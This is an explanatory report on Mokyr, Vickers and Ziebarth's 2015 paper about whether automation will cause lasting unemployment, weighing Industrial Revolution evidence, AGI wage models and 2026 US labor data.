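# Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth on whether automation is different this time

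## What did the 2015 paper ask, and what history does its answer rest on?

Economists have argued since the eighteenth century about whether machines permanently take work away from people. In the summer of 2015, the economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth published *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, as part of a symposium that also included an article by the labor economist David Autor. The three historians compared the fears of their own day with those of the Industrial Revolution, the mechanization of British industry that began in the 1760s, and asked in their subtitle whether this time was different.

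Mokyr had taught at Northwestern University since 1974 and has since won the Nobel prize in economics. Vickers took his doctorate at Northwestern in 2013 and then joined Auburn University in Alabama. RePEc, a database of economic research, lists his articles on cartels and wages in the Great Depression, the courts of Victorian England and inequality in eighteenth-century Spain. Ziebarth, who co-wrote much of the Depression work, also trained at Northwestern and was teaching at the University of Iowa when the paper appeared.

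When Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth wrote, people feared both that machines would soon do most of the work and that invention was running out, though the two fears seem to exclude each other. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, raised both within about a year. He speculated publicly about secular stagnation, a long spell of weak growth, and lectured on the possibility that technology was eroding employment. Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen argued that the great age of innovation was over. Mokyr and colleagues observed that worry about technology has often come when growth was flagging, as in the 1930s and 1970s, so they did not find the combination strange.

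Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth sorted worries about technology into three kinds. First, machines might replace labor, causing unemployment and more inequality, at least for a while. Second, work might dehumanize people, as critics of the early factories believed, or the disappearance of work might. Third, technical progress might run out. The rest of this report covers the fear for jobs.

Technological unemployment is joblessness that arises when machines replace workers faster than new work appears for them. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, reviewed the 153 articles in twelve economics journals that use the term and found that most definitions were brief and imprecise. The *Oxford Dictionary of Economics* applies it to workers whose particular skill a machine has made redundant, whether or not total unemployment rises. Other economists apply it only when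 the national unemployment rate changes. If a machine puts workers in one trade out of work but the national rate stays the same, they are technologically unemployed only under the dictionary's definition. Economists also haven't agreed on how long a person must be out of work to count.

The 2015 paper gives no formal definition either. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth deny large-scale technological unemployment, and in a summary for the London School of Economics business blog, they specified that they meant widespread and long-term idleness. Refuting them therefore requires evidence that many people were short of work for a long time, not just that a trade died.

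### The historical premise

Most economists who lived through the Industrial Revolution expected some harm in the short run and gains later. James Steuart wrote in 1767 that machines would normally put people out of work only if they were introduced very suddenly, and then only for a time. David Ricardo came to a gloomier view half a century later. Mokyr and colleagues hold that even temporary unemployment did not occur on a large scale, citing a page of Mokyr's own 2002 book, *The Gifts of Athena*. Britain kept no national unemployment series at the time, so their case depends heavily on indirect evidence.

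Some of that evidence concerns riots that people now remember as revolts against machines. The Luddites broke machinery in the textile districts between 1811 and 1816, but their grievances differed from place to place. In Nottingham, where the trouble started, workers cared more about low wages and working practices than about mechanization itself. In Lancashire, the machines seem to have been a convenient target in a quarrel with employers. The wool-croppers of Yorkshire, a well-organized trade, were the only Luddites who clearly set out to slow mechanization. The authors argue that the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830–32, in which farm laborers smashed threshing machines, were aimed as much at cheap Irish migrant labor as at the machines. They compare both movements to Occupy Wall Street, which had many causes and unclear goals, and conclude that historians have greatly exaggerated the role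 of fear of machines.

They add that working-class leaders complained of long hours in the mills, which would be strange if the problem was a lack of work. They also note that by the late nineteenth century economists outside the Marxist tradition had largely stopped discussing "the machinery question". This is weak evidence, since economists could easily have overlooked people whom nobody counted. The complaints about hours are better evidence, but only for places that had mills.

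Handloom weavers, who wove cloth at home, and framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-driven frames, lost their livelihoods to the factories quite rapidly after 1815. While factory wages rose, the real incomes of most domestic workers and independent artisans fell. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth call this painful but "by and large a one-generation affair". They rely on John Lyons's study of Lancashire weaving families, in which he found that the weavers' children moved into other work. After 1840, emigration to North America was another option.

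Five years later, Mokyr's *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation* (2020) gave a longer and less reassuring account of the weavers. A parliamentary committee of the 1830s estimated that 800,000 people or more depended wholly on the loom, and the historian Duncan Bythell put the number of weavers in cotton alone at 200,000 to 250,000. Many of them wove only part time, and Bythell thought the trade disappeared with remarkable speed and ease. Mokyr thought the speed was harmful because it left a whole generation no time to adapt, and he accepted that even optimistic accounts treat the weavers as the leading English example of technological unemployment. The size of the occupation is hard to reconcile with the statement that no such unemployment happened on a large scale. The statement can still hold if most weavers, or at least their children, soon found other work, so it depends heavily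 on Lyons.

Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth largely side with the pessimists on pay. They cite Charles Feinstein's estimates, which show almost no rise in British wages before 1815 and a rise of less than 30 percent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s, or under 0.4 percent a year. Mokyr's earlier work on consumption found similarly slow growth, of well under half a percent a year from the late 1810s to the late 1840s. The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth, reviewing the evidence in 2004, concluded that workers had received these modest gains in return for longer and more intense hours in dangerous, unhealthy workplaces. By many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the rise in productivity. Mokyr and his colleagues see the real harm of industrialization in pay and working conditions rather than in the number of jobs.

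### Newer evidence on rioters, spinners and bootmakers

Voth later studied the Swing riots with Bruno Caprettini, and their results bear directly on the claim about exaggerated fears. Before mechanization, farm laborers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks with a flail. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used 549 newspaper advertisements and a set of agricultural surveys to find which parishes had the machines, then compared their locations with records of more than 3,000 incidents of unrest. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes without a threshing machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one.

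A comparison like this can mislead if, for instance, farmers who expected trouble didn't buy machines. Caprettini and Voth addressed this problem by using differences in soil. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, which English farmers tended to sow on light soils rather than heavy clay, so soil influenced where the machines went but had no obvious link to how unruly the laborers were. Parishes with lighter soil did have more machines and more riots in 1830–32, although they had been no more unruly in earlier decades. The size of the effect is less convincing than its direction. The soil method implies that each extra machine caused more than six extra riots, though the average parish had only 0.3 riots, while a plain regression gives about 0.4 extra riots per machine.

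So Mokyr and colleagues understated the role of machines in the Swing riots. They were right that the riots had many causes, and Caprettini and Voth agree, listing a bad harvest, news of revolutions in France and Belgium, the enclosure of common land and a strained system of poor relief. They also list Irish immigration, citing the 2015 paper, but lacked the data to test it. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the unrest to a wildfire, saying that somebody will always throw a match and that the question is why the forest was dry.

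Caprettini and Voth's evidence on unemployment is more modest. In 1834, winter unemployment was 7.6 percent where the machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere, with no difference in summer. Two percentage points could mean real misery in a village with no other work in January, but it is not mass unemployment. Machines also had only about a third as much effect on rioting in parishes closer to a manufacturing center. Caprettini and Voth call that result only suggestive, but it fits the idea that laborers who could leave for other work did not need to riot.

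Hand spinning is a much harder case for the premise. Allen's *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* describes how the spinning factories of the 1780s produced so much cheap yarn that demand for handloom weavers soared, and the weavers enjoyed a golden age before the power loom reached them. But before the factories, the people who made yarn were mostly women working at spinning wheels in their own homes. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth discuss weavers, knitters and croppers, but not these women.

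Benjamin Schneider, an economic historian at Cambridge who co-wrote the survey of definitions, has tried to establish what became of the spinners. *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* summarizes his 2026 article in *Past & Present* and names Mokyr among the scholars who doubt that technology has ever caused large-scale job losses and long-term unemployment. Schneider estimates that around 1770 spinning employed about 700,000 people, or 8 percent of the British population, nearly all of them women and some of them children. It was probably the largest source of employment outside agriculture. Women fitted it around other work, especially when farms did not need them. Over the next six decades, output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold.

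Without unemployment statistics, Schneider assembled more than 200 written sources that describe what work women could get. The agricultural writer Arthur Young, touring England around 1770, found work for women widely available and reported spinning in more than half of the places for which he gave information. In 1797 Frederick Eden still found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. Work for women was scarcer by 1834, when a royal commission on poor relief published the replies of 1,563 parishes to a questionnaire. Of these parishes, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women, 19 percent (some of them the same parishes) called the work seasonal, and 14 percent had none. Among the places that appear both in Young's tours and in the replies, more than 40 percent had spinning around 1770. None reported it in the 1830s, when half had little or irregular work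 for women.

The factories created too few jobs to replace those lost. In the 1851 census, jobs directly created by the new textile machines employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider calculates that about 7.5 percent of the population would have had to find some other kind of work. He grants that some of them surely did, and that the sources cannot show exactly how many did not. The parish replies record every shortage of women's work in 1834, whatever its cause, so they cannot isolate the share due to spinning machines, though a number of parishes named the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

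Even with a generous allowance for these gaps, the finding weakens the premise at its most important point, because it concerns a very large group that was still short of work some sixty years after the first machines, longer than a single generation. It also greatly weakens the argument from long hours. Factory hands in Lancashire could be overworked while women in a Suffolk village had no work all winter, and only the factory hands had leaders whose complaints later historians would quote. Schneider does call the case atypical, because spinning employed so many people and its productivity rose so fast. The case therefore doesn't show that mechanization usually causes mass unemployment, but it does count against Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth's claim that mass unemployment had not happened.

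The evidence from bootmaking gives more support to Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth. Vipond (2020), in *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain*, began with their disagreement with the economic historian Carl Frey. Frey stresses the devastation that machines caused during industrialization, while the three doubt its scale. Vipond pointed out that nobody had measured it. She chose bootmaking because it mechanized while the British state was taking detailed censuses, and because householders often described their work closely enough to show whether they bound, riveted or made the whole boot.

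In the late 1850s manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy leather. According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, workers using it could produce more than four times as much as those using the old methods, and in at least one district thousands went on strike for over a year to keep it out. Yet England had about 220,000 bootmakers in 1851 and still had about 213,000 in 1911, because cheaper boots sold in larger numbers. Using more than 170 million individual census records from 1851 to 1911, Vipond finds that 152,000 artisanal jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones emerged, according to the abstract of her recent paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*. The old craft shrank because young men stopped entering it, while established bootmakers rarely lost their jobs.

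This supports Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth in two ways: an industry can mechanize completely without employing far fewer people overall, and it can adjust through fewer young people entering the old trades instead of through dismissals. It also shows a harm that unemployment figures would miss, since young men who never became bootmakers would not be counted as unemployed bootmakers. Many of them would also have had to move, because the old craftsmen had worked all over England, while nearly half of the jobs in the new occupations were in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire. The case comes from the second half of the century, after the decades on which the 2015 paper bases its claim, so it cannot replace the missing figures on weavers or spinners.

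Vipond attributes the mild outcome largely to pace. She told Platypus Economics that the change was slow enough for older workers to finish their careers in the old trade, which is close to what Steuart supposed in 1767 and what Mokyr wrote in 2020 about the weavers. But pace cannot be the whole explanation, because hand spinning also took decades to disappear, and villages were still short of work for women at the end. Demand for boots was strong and the industry had new jobs, though in another county, whereas the spinning mills needed only a small fraction of the workers that hand spinning had employed.

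## Why does the paper say this time could differ, and why do its authors still expect work to last?

Workers who lost their trade in the nineteenth century could move only into work that machines could not do, and there was plenty of it. The machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced strength and dexterity, but Mokyr and colleagues point out that they could not reason, compare, compute, read, hear or make snap decisions. The three wrote that if artificial intelligence and robotics kept improving as they were in 2015, future machines would do these things too, "at least in certain contexts and to a certain extent". They therefore found it "frighteningly plausible that this time will be different".

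Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth fear that large parts of the labor market would be dislocated or "hollowed out", meaning that middle-skill jobs would shrink relative to high-skill and low-skill ones. They took the term from Lawrence Katz and Robert Margo, who had found the same pattern in nineteenth-century American manufacturing, so only its spread to work that depends on thinking and perceiving would be new. Mokyr and colleagues still judge "long-term, ineradicable technological unemployment" to be highly unlikely. They expect most people to keep useful work, though some might need public money on top of their wages.

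Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth concede that this time could differ, but they still expect work to last. They cite comparative advantage, products and occupations that nobody can yet foresee, and the poor record of people who predicted the end of work.

### Comparative advantage

A producer has an absolute advantage over another in a good if it makes more of the good per hour, and a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other goods to make it. Mokyr and colleagues call it "nonsensical" to suppose that computers and robots could have both advantages over people in every activity, which is correct as arithmetic.

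Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 100 reports or inspect 20 homes, while a person can draft one report or inspect one home. The machine is better at both jobs, but it could draft five reports in the time it takes to inspect one home, while the person could draft only one. If the person spends an hour drafting, they add one report. If they spend it inspecting, they free three minutes of machine time, which is enough for five reports. So the person should inspect. This would still be true if the machine were ten times faster at both jobs, because it could still draft five reports in the time it took to inspect one home. Comparative advantage would disappear only if the machine were better than the person by the same factor at everything.

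The principle doesn't guarantee a living wage. If anyone can rent machine time at $400 an hour, a machine inspection costs $20, and no customer will pay a person more than that for an hour spent inspecting a home. If the rent falls to $40, the most a person can earn is $2 an hour. Drafting reports would pay even less. Inspecting homes is still useful, and the person is still the right one to do it, but they can't live on the pay.

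Mokyr and colleagues claimed only that the law of comparative advantage "strongly suggests" useful tasks for most workers, so the example does not refute them. But it shows how much their answer depends on the public supplement to wages. Where there is a minimum wage, or where benefits pay more than $2 an hour, nobody will inspect homes for $2, and the fall in wages will become joblessness.

Real machines need supervision, which helps the human inspector somewhat. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) presents a theoretical model of why job losses appear before new jobs do. In the model, a firm gives a task to AI exactly when an acceptable result costs no more than having a person do the work, counting failed attempts and the wages of whoever checks the output. If a person on the inspector's wage had to spend half an hour checking each machine inspection, the ceiling on an inspector's pay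 would rise from $20 to $40 an hour, but the ceiling would still fall in proportion to the rent.

People can also lose tasks that they do more cheaply than a machine. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) treats a job as a sequence of steps and proves that the cheapest arrangement sometimes gives AI a step at which the human is better, no matter how large the human's lead. This happens because letting a machine run through several steps in a row can cost less than handing one in the middle back to a person. The textbook principle compares tasks in isolation, but employers don't always buy them separately.

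### Wages when machines can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, works out the general case. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with enough computing power, or compute. He also assumes that compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Other work, such as the arts or hospitality, is supplementary, and growth can continue without more of it. In the long run, machines take on all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves.

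For a worker whose best task machines also perform, the long-run wage is

W = A × CEU,

where A is the price of a unit of compute and CEU, the "compute-equivalent units", is the amount of compute needed to replicate the most compute-hungry task the worker can do. In the example, A is $400 per machine hour and CEU is one-twentieth of an hour, which gives $20. People who do supplementary work that machines leave alone earn less than this formula would give them, because at a higher wage it would pay to automate them.

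Restrepo considers the objection that comparative advantage should make people and machines specialize. He answers that Ricardo's theory doesn't require both sides to specialize. When a large country trades with a small one, the large one may keep producing both goods, and its costs then set the goods' relative price. Machines correspond to the large country. In the example, they both draft reports and inspect homes, so their rent determines what a human inspector can charge.

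The model is less bleak than the $2 wage suggests. Output keeps growing in step with compute, so the price of compute settles above zero and wages stop falling. Restrepo also uses a thought experiment to prove that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. If a representative group of workers withdrew to a zone without AGI and produced as they used to, they would earn their old wages. If those wages were higher than what they earned outside, the economy could raise its output by sending them there, and a competitive economy would already have done so.

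The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. But a zone without AGI would also need farmland and energy, and would have to compete for them with the economy that uses AGI. Restrepo replies that AGI would help to expand such resources, and that even if it did not, the sum of wages and returns to land would still rise. Wages alone could still fall, which would hurt workers who own no land. The theorem also concerns only the total, so pay for some skills can fall sharply even as the total rises.

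Labor's share of income goes to zero in any case. A thousand of the home inspectors add as much to output as 50 machines, so they would receive half of all income if they worked alongside 50 machines. If there were 5,000 machines, their share would fall to about 1 percent, though they would still earn $20 an hour.

An earlier model, in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), gives a darker path for wages. It ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines automate increasingly complex ones. Wages rise at first, because automation makes the economy more productive, and then fall as machines displace labor. If task complexity has a limit, full automation arrives in finite time and wages collapse, however much people save. Wages rise forever if complexity is unlimited and enough very complex tasks remain. In one "aggressive" scenario, full automation takes five years.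 Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation could benefit workers considerably, though the lost output would grow.

The two models conflict less than they seem to. Restrepo compares the final state with an economy that has no compute, rather than with the peak along the way. In his model too, a group's pay drops if a technical breakthrough suddenly automates the last of its tasks. The larger disagreement is over whether machines will remain unable to do some work, and neither model can settle that. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) adds a case between the extremes. Firms in this model compare each person with the rental price of a machine. Along one path the paper plots, people valued for their own output leave employment as AI improves, while those who are good at coordinating others move into teams of AI workers and keep their jobs. Wages fall for both groups.

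Comparative advantage supports the view of Mokyr and colleagues that people will still have useful tasks to do, but it provides almost no support for their case on pay. That case depends on there being some kind of work that machines cannot do cheaply.

### Occupations nobody could foresee

Economists distinguish process innovation, which makes existing goods with less input and often less labor, from product innovation, which creates new goods and jobs making them. Mokyr and colleagues think early nineteenth-century economists essentially missed product innovation. The new factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and later inventions created whole industries. A displaced weaver's children could become engineers or telegraph operators. Nobody in 1820 could have predicted the job of online-reputation manager, and people in 2050 or 2080 will consider some products necessities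 that hardly anyone has imagined yet.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who predicts the end of work from a list of existing jobs that machines could do, but it is weaker as a forecast. A new product creates human work only if people can do that work more cheaply than machines. The telegraph, for example, needed operators because no machine of the time could read a message. The first reason Mokyr and colleagues give for why the Luddites' fears did not come true is that early machines could replace only a limited number of human activities. Their concession that this time could differ puts that limit in doubt.

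Another problem is that new tasks can take decades to become widespread. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson agree that such tasks are the most powerful way for technology to raise the demand for labor. But in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), they write that new tasks were not widespread in Britain until after about 1850, some eighty years after machines began to transform cotton spinning.

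Vickers and Ziebarth, two of the three authors, soon raised doubts of their own in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* (2019), a working paper for the United Nations. They called it luck that earlier breakthroughs such as electricity had produced so many new products as well as cheaper processes, and found it "tempting to conclude" that AI would bring relatively more process innovation and less product innovation. They also described a model by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which new tasks keep appearing that people at first do more cheaply than machines. Under some assumptions, new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, but under others, if labor is expensive enough, machines end up doing everything. Vickers and Ziebarth concluded that the theory does not guarantee human employment in the long run.

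### The record of failed forecasts

In 1819 David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he reversed his view in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of his *Principles*. He reasoned that employers pay workers from a limited stock of capital, the wage fund, so money spent on a machine is no longer available for wages, and employment can fall. Mokyr and colleagues argue that if someone so brilliant could be "so terribly wrong" about the overall demand for labor, modern economists should be careful about predicting the end of work.

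Even by Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth's own account, Ricardo did not forecast a permanent loss of work. Earlier in the same article, they explain that he thought the case in which machinery harms workers was rather restrictive, and that he expected higher productivity to increase saving and eventually the demand for labor.

Acemoglu and Johnson read Ricardo more favorably still, and think he was right to change his mind. The writer John Barton had put the case against machinery to him by letter in 1817, and Ricardo had rejected it. Acemoglu and Johnson infer that events, rather than arguments, changed his view. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on the Poor Laws while handloom weavers were protesting about their pay. A weaver's average weekly wage had fallen from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson admit that nobody has found the moment when Ricardo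 changed his mind, but a later summary of their work from MIT, the Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), states the link between these events and his change of mind as fact.

Their figures also make it hard to blame the power loom for most of the fall in wages. In 1820 cotton factories employed only about 11,000 weavers, while some 240,000 worked at handlooms, and the number of handloom weavers had been rising for decades. The trade was easy to enter and had become overcrowded, which would explain part of the decline even without machines. Ricardo may therefore have been only partly right about the cause of the weavers' distress.

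Either way, his case is poor evidence that people who worry about automation are usually wrong. In a private letter of 1821 he went further, writing that if machinery could do all the work that labor did, there "would be no demand for labor". Nineteenth-century machines came nowhere near doing all that work, so the period provides no test of his claim. Restrepo's model implies that the claim is too strong, since people would still find work at a wage tied to the price of compute.

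Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* (1995) contains a much better example of a failed prediction. Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader's forecast that in thirty years, perhaps one worker in fifty would be enough to meet the world's demand for goods. Mokyr and colleagues cited the forecast twenty years later. Vickers and Ziebarth repeated it in 2019 and noted that it had not come true, adding "(yet)". The thirty years ended in 2025, and the prediction was far off.

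Such failures are a reason to distrust predicted dates. They are weaker evidence about what happens once machines can do cognitive work, because machines mostly could not do it when those forecasts were made. Mokyr and colleagues close with Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If that is right, we should expect a string of premature alarms whether or not a large change is coming.

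### What the authors have said since

Vickers and Ziebarth are noticeably more worried in their 2019 paper than in the 2015 one they wrote with Mokyr. They thanked him for the earlier work but made clear that he bore no responsibility for the new one. They used the words "frighteningly plausible" again, this time specifically about the distribution of the gains. They could imagine large parts of the labor market being hollowed out in perhaps twenty years, though they attached a question mark to that figure.

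Vickers and Ziebarth also judged the response to the computer revolution of the late twentieth century "overall a failure", partly because governments had done so little. They attributed much of the success of earlier transitions to luck. A transition seems to go well, they argued, when a booming sector can absorb the surplus workers. Manufacturing did so in the first two industrial revolutions but not in the Depression of the 1930s, and home building did so for a while before the crash of 2008. No government had planned for these sectors to grow at the right moment. Vickers and Ziebarth admitted that their argument rests on a small sample. But if past workers found new jobs because of lucky timing, their success is weaker evidence that the next ones will.

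Vickers and Ziebarth's strongest argument against relying on precedent is the example of Thomas Malthus, who held that population growth would always erase gains in living standards. He was roughly right about all of history up to his own time, but he published just as the pattern was breaking. They warn that optimism based on earlier industrial revolutions could fail in the same way.

They remained "relatively optimistic" that there would be no widespread mass unemployment for at least the next several decades. This assurance is more limited than the one from 2015, and it depends on how far AI advances. They thought AI at or above the human level might be such a break that history offered little guidance, but in 2019 it seemed to them "quite far off". The achievements they had in mind were translating words, labeling images and beating the best human player at Go. AI has since advanced far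 beyond these, so that condition matters much more now than it did in 2019.

Mokyr has been more confident about jobs. In November 2025, a few weeks after his Nobel prize was announced, he was asked in an interview, Aventine's *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI* (2025), whether AI would destroy work without replacing it. He recalled the 2015 article and its question, and said the answer was "basically: No". He called it rash to say how AI would change the world, but he repeated the argument about unforeseeable jobs and added one that the 2015 paper does not make. He expects a shortage of workers rather than jobs, because populations are aging, people work fewer hours over a lifetime than they did a century ago, and the great movement of women into paid work has ended.

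The demographic trend is real, but the argument assumes much of what is in dispute, because a shrinking workforce improves the prospects of the remaining workers only if machines cannot fill the gap. In the long run Restrepo describes, the wage of anyone whose work machines can also do depends on the price of compute, not on the number of people looking for jobs. An aging country might then fill its vacancies with machines, with no upward pressure on pay.

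Mokyr worries about the speed of change. Major technologies used to spread slowly enough for labor relations and the organization of work to adjust, he said in October 2025 in Marketplace's *Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr on innovation, AI, and humans messing things up*. If change is very quick, institutions will fall behind and "societies could be in trouble". In *The Past and Future of Innovation*, the slides for his Nobel lecture that December, Mokyr (2025) drew a comparison with evolution: species can adapt to a changing environment unless it changes too fast, and sudden shocks can cause mass extinctions. He described the recent acceleration of technology as a source of concern for that reason. This concern is in tension with the answer "basically: No", since the past transitions behind that answer were slow.

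In November 2026, in Chicago Booth Review's *What a Nobel Laureate Fears More than AI*, Mokyr again said that he feared for political and social institutions more than he feared AI. He called investment in AI "something of a speculative bubble", though not an abnormal one. He would still move faster, because aging populations and a warming climate are urgent problems.

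## What did the authors expect for wages, participation and the jobs that remain?

Even if most people keep useful work, it matters how many hours they get and what they earn. Mokyr and colleagues were hardly worried about how much people will work on average, but they were worried about how that work will be shared out.

### Hours of work

The economist Angus Maddison estimated that annual hours per worker in the rich Western economies fell from about 2,950 in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998. Mokyr and colleagues thought it would be odd for economists to worry about this decline, since some earlier economists had hoped for it. They also argued that free time is worth more than it used to be. Before industrialization, leisure often meant sitting in the dark, but people can now enjoy games, films and concerts at home at almost no cost.

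Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth expected leisure to keep growing. They didn't predict how fast, and they knew how wrong such a prediction could be. The American factory week shrank from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and at that rate it would have reached 25.4 hours by 2015. In October 2026 it was 40.5 hours, according to the US government's monthly jobs report, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). AI has not obviously shortened the working day so far. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, cites a workplace analytics company's finding that people who use AI work 90 minutes more a day than people who don't, though busy people may be more likely to use it.

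The extra leisure has gone mostly to people with little schooling. Between 1965 and 2003, Americans who had not finished high school gained almost ten hours of leisure a week, much of it spent watching television, while college graduates gained less than one. Mokyr and colleagues attributed this to the most skilled people working harder and less skilled people losing work outright. Only the loss of work resembles technological unemployment. As evidence of that loss, they compared unemployment and labor-force participation (the share of people working or looking for work) between high school and college graduates.

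### Unemployment and participation

The 2015 paper gives March 2015 unemployment rates of 6.0 percent for people whose education ended with high school and 3.5 percent for those with a bachelor's degree, and a gap of 17 percentage points between the two groups in labor force participation. Both unemployment rates are wrong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put them at 5.3 and 2.5 percent with seasonal adjustment, or 5.7 and 2.4 percent without it.

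The 6.0 percent rate for high school graduates is the 2014 average in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population 25 years and over*. The same table gives 3.2 percent for everyone with a bachelor's degree or more. People with advanced degrees are unemployed less often, so the rate for those with only a bachelor's degree must have been higher, and 3.5 percent is plausible. *Unemployment rate, by education, 2007 and the last 12 months*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, also gives 3.5 percent for May 2014 to April 2015, but its high school rate is 7.1 percent, so it must cover a somewhat different population. Most likely the authors used 2014 averages and misdated them. The mistake doesn't weaken their argument, because the true unemployment gap in March 2015 was slightly wider than the one they printed. Their participation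 gap is correct.

The same comparison for October 2026 looks like this:

| Aged 25 and over, seasonally adjusted | March 2015 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, high school only | 5.3% | 3.8% |
| Unemployment, bachelor's degree or more | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Participation, high school only | 57.3% | 56.6% |
| Participation, bachelor's degree or more | 74.3% | 71.2% |
| Share with a job, high school only | 54.2% | 54.4% |
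| Share with a job, bachelor's degree or more | 72.5% | 69.4% |

Mokyr and colleagues described work as diverging between college graduates and people with only a high school education. Since then, the gaps in unemployment and participation have both narrowed. Monthly figures are noisy, but the unemployment gap was at most 1.9 points from June to October 2026, down from 2.8 in March 2015. The participation gap fell to 14.6 points, mainly because the graduates' rate dropped. The participation figures include retired people, so aging among graduates could explain much of that drop without automation. People with only a high school education are about as likely to have a job as they were in 2015.

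The November report was harder to interpret. Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent, but Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, points out that it fell because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Payrolls dropped by 6,000, far less than the monthly change of about 122,000 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers statistically significant. Rainey quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who thought the report "awesomely strong" and said that employers were running out of people to hire. Mokyr has lately been predicting such a shortage of workers. But hourly pay had risen only 3 percent over the year, while prices rose 3.7 percent, and employers who are short of workers usually have to raise pay by more than that.

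### Pay and crowding

In their 2015 paper, Mokyr and colleagues worried about pay because they thought routine tasks, with little unpredictable variation, were the most likely to be mechanized. Jobs were harder to automate if they required people to adjust constantly to new information and new physical settings and to coordinate fine movements with their senses. Many routine factory and office jobs were middle-skill, a pattern that Autor explains in the same issue.

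Mokyr and colleagues believed that workers displaced by automation had already begun crowding into other jobs and holding down pay there. If an office replaces its bookkeepers with software, for example, few of them can become surgeons, so some compete for work in shops and warehouses. Pay there is then lower than it would otherwise be, even though those jobs haven't been automated. Mokyr and colleagues could imagine an ever-larger share of people working for relatively low wages, and critics can fairly point out that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that those wages will stay above any particular level.

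Pay by education shows little sign of crowding up to 2023. In 2014 the median full-time worker with only a high school diploma earned $668 a week, and the median worker with only a bachelor's degree earned $1,101, or 65 percent more, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2015). In 2023 the figures were $899 and $1,493, a difference of 66 percent, according to the Bureau's *Median Weekly Earnings and Unemployment Rate by Educational Attainment, 2023*. Before adjusting for inflation, pay rose 45 percent for workers who had not finished high school and about 35 percent for the other two groups. If crowding had been the main force on wages, pay should have risen more slowly for the least educated workers.

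These medians leave out part-timers and people without jobs, and schooling is only a rough guide to the work somebody does. They also stop before AI could do much office work unaided, so they test the paper's expectations about older computers. Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, gives a hint about AI itself. It reports an analysis by the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which found that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a job, that those aged 35 and over suffer most, and that the new job is exposed to AI too. This sounds more like moving sideways into another threatened occupation than crowding into work at the bottom.

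### Layoffs and hiring blamed on AI

Government figures measure jobs and pay but not why they change. The most quoted numbers on causes come from Goldman Sachs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs tied to AI data centers.

Even if AI caused every one of these layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026, they would equal only about one in 800 of the Americans now employed. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, objects that the bank has not shown how it counts. A Chinese summary of the report, 中财网's *高盛AI报告* (2026), explains that the total includes only cuts that companies announced publicly and attributed to AI. The number could be too high, because a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway when sales were poor. It could also be too low,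 because companies that cut quietly or just stop hiring are not counted. The layoffs counted have slowed recently, to about 1,200 in October from an average of about 5,000 a month, and according to 中财网 companies now mostly blame market and economic conditions.

The construction figure is an estimate of the number of jobs above the normal trend. It can't simply be subtracted from the layoffs, many of which happened years ago to people who have since found other work. It may also fall once the data centers are finished. It is still useful for the 2015 paper's argument as an example of new technology creating demand for work that machines can't yet do, but it doesn't show whether a laid-off graphic designer can get one of these jobs.

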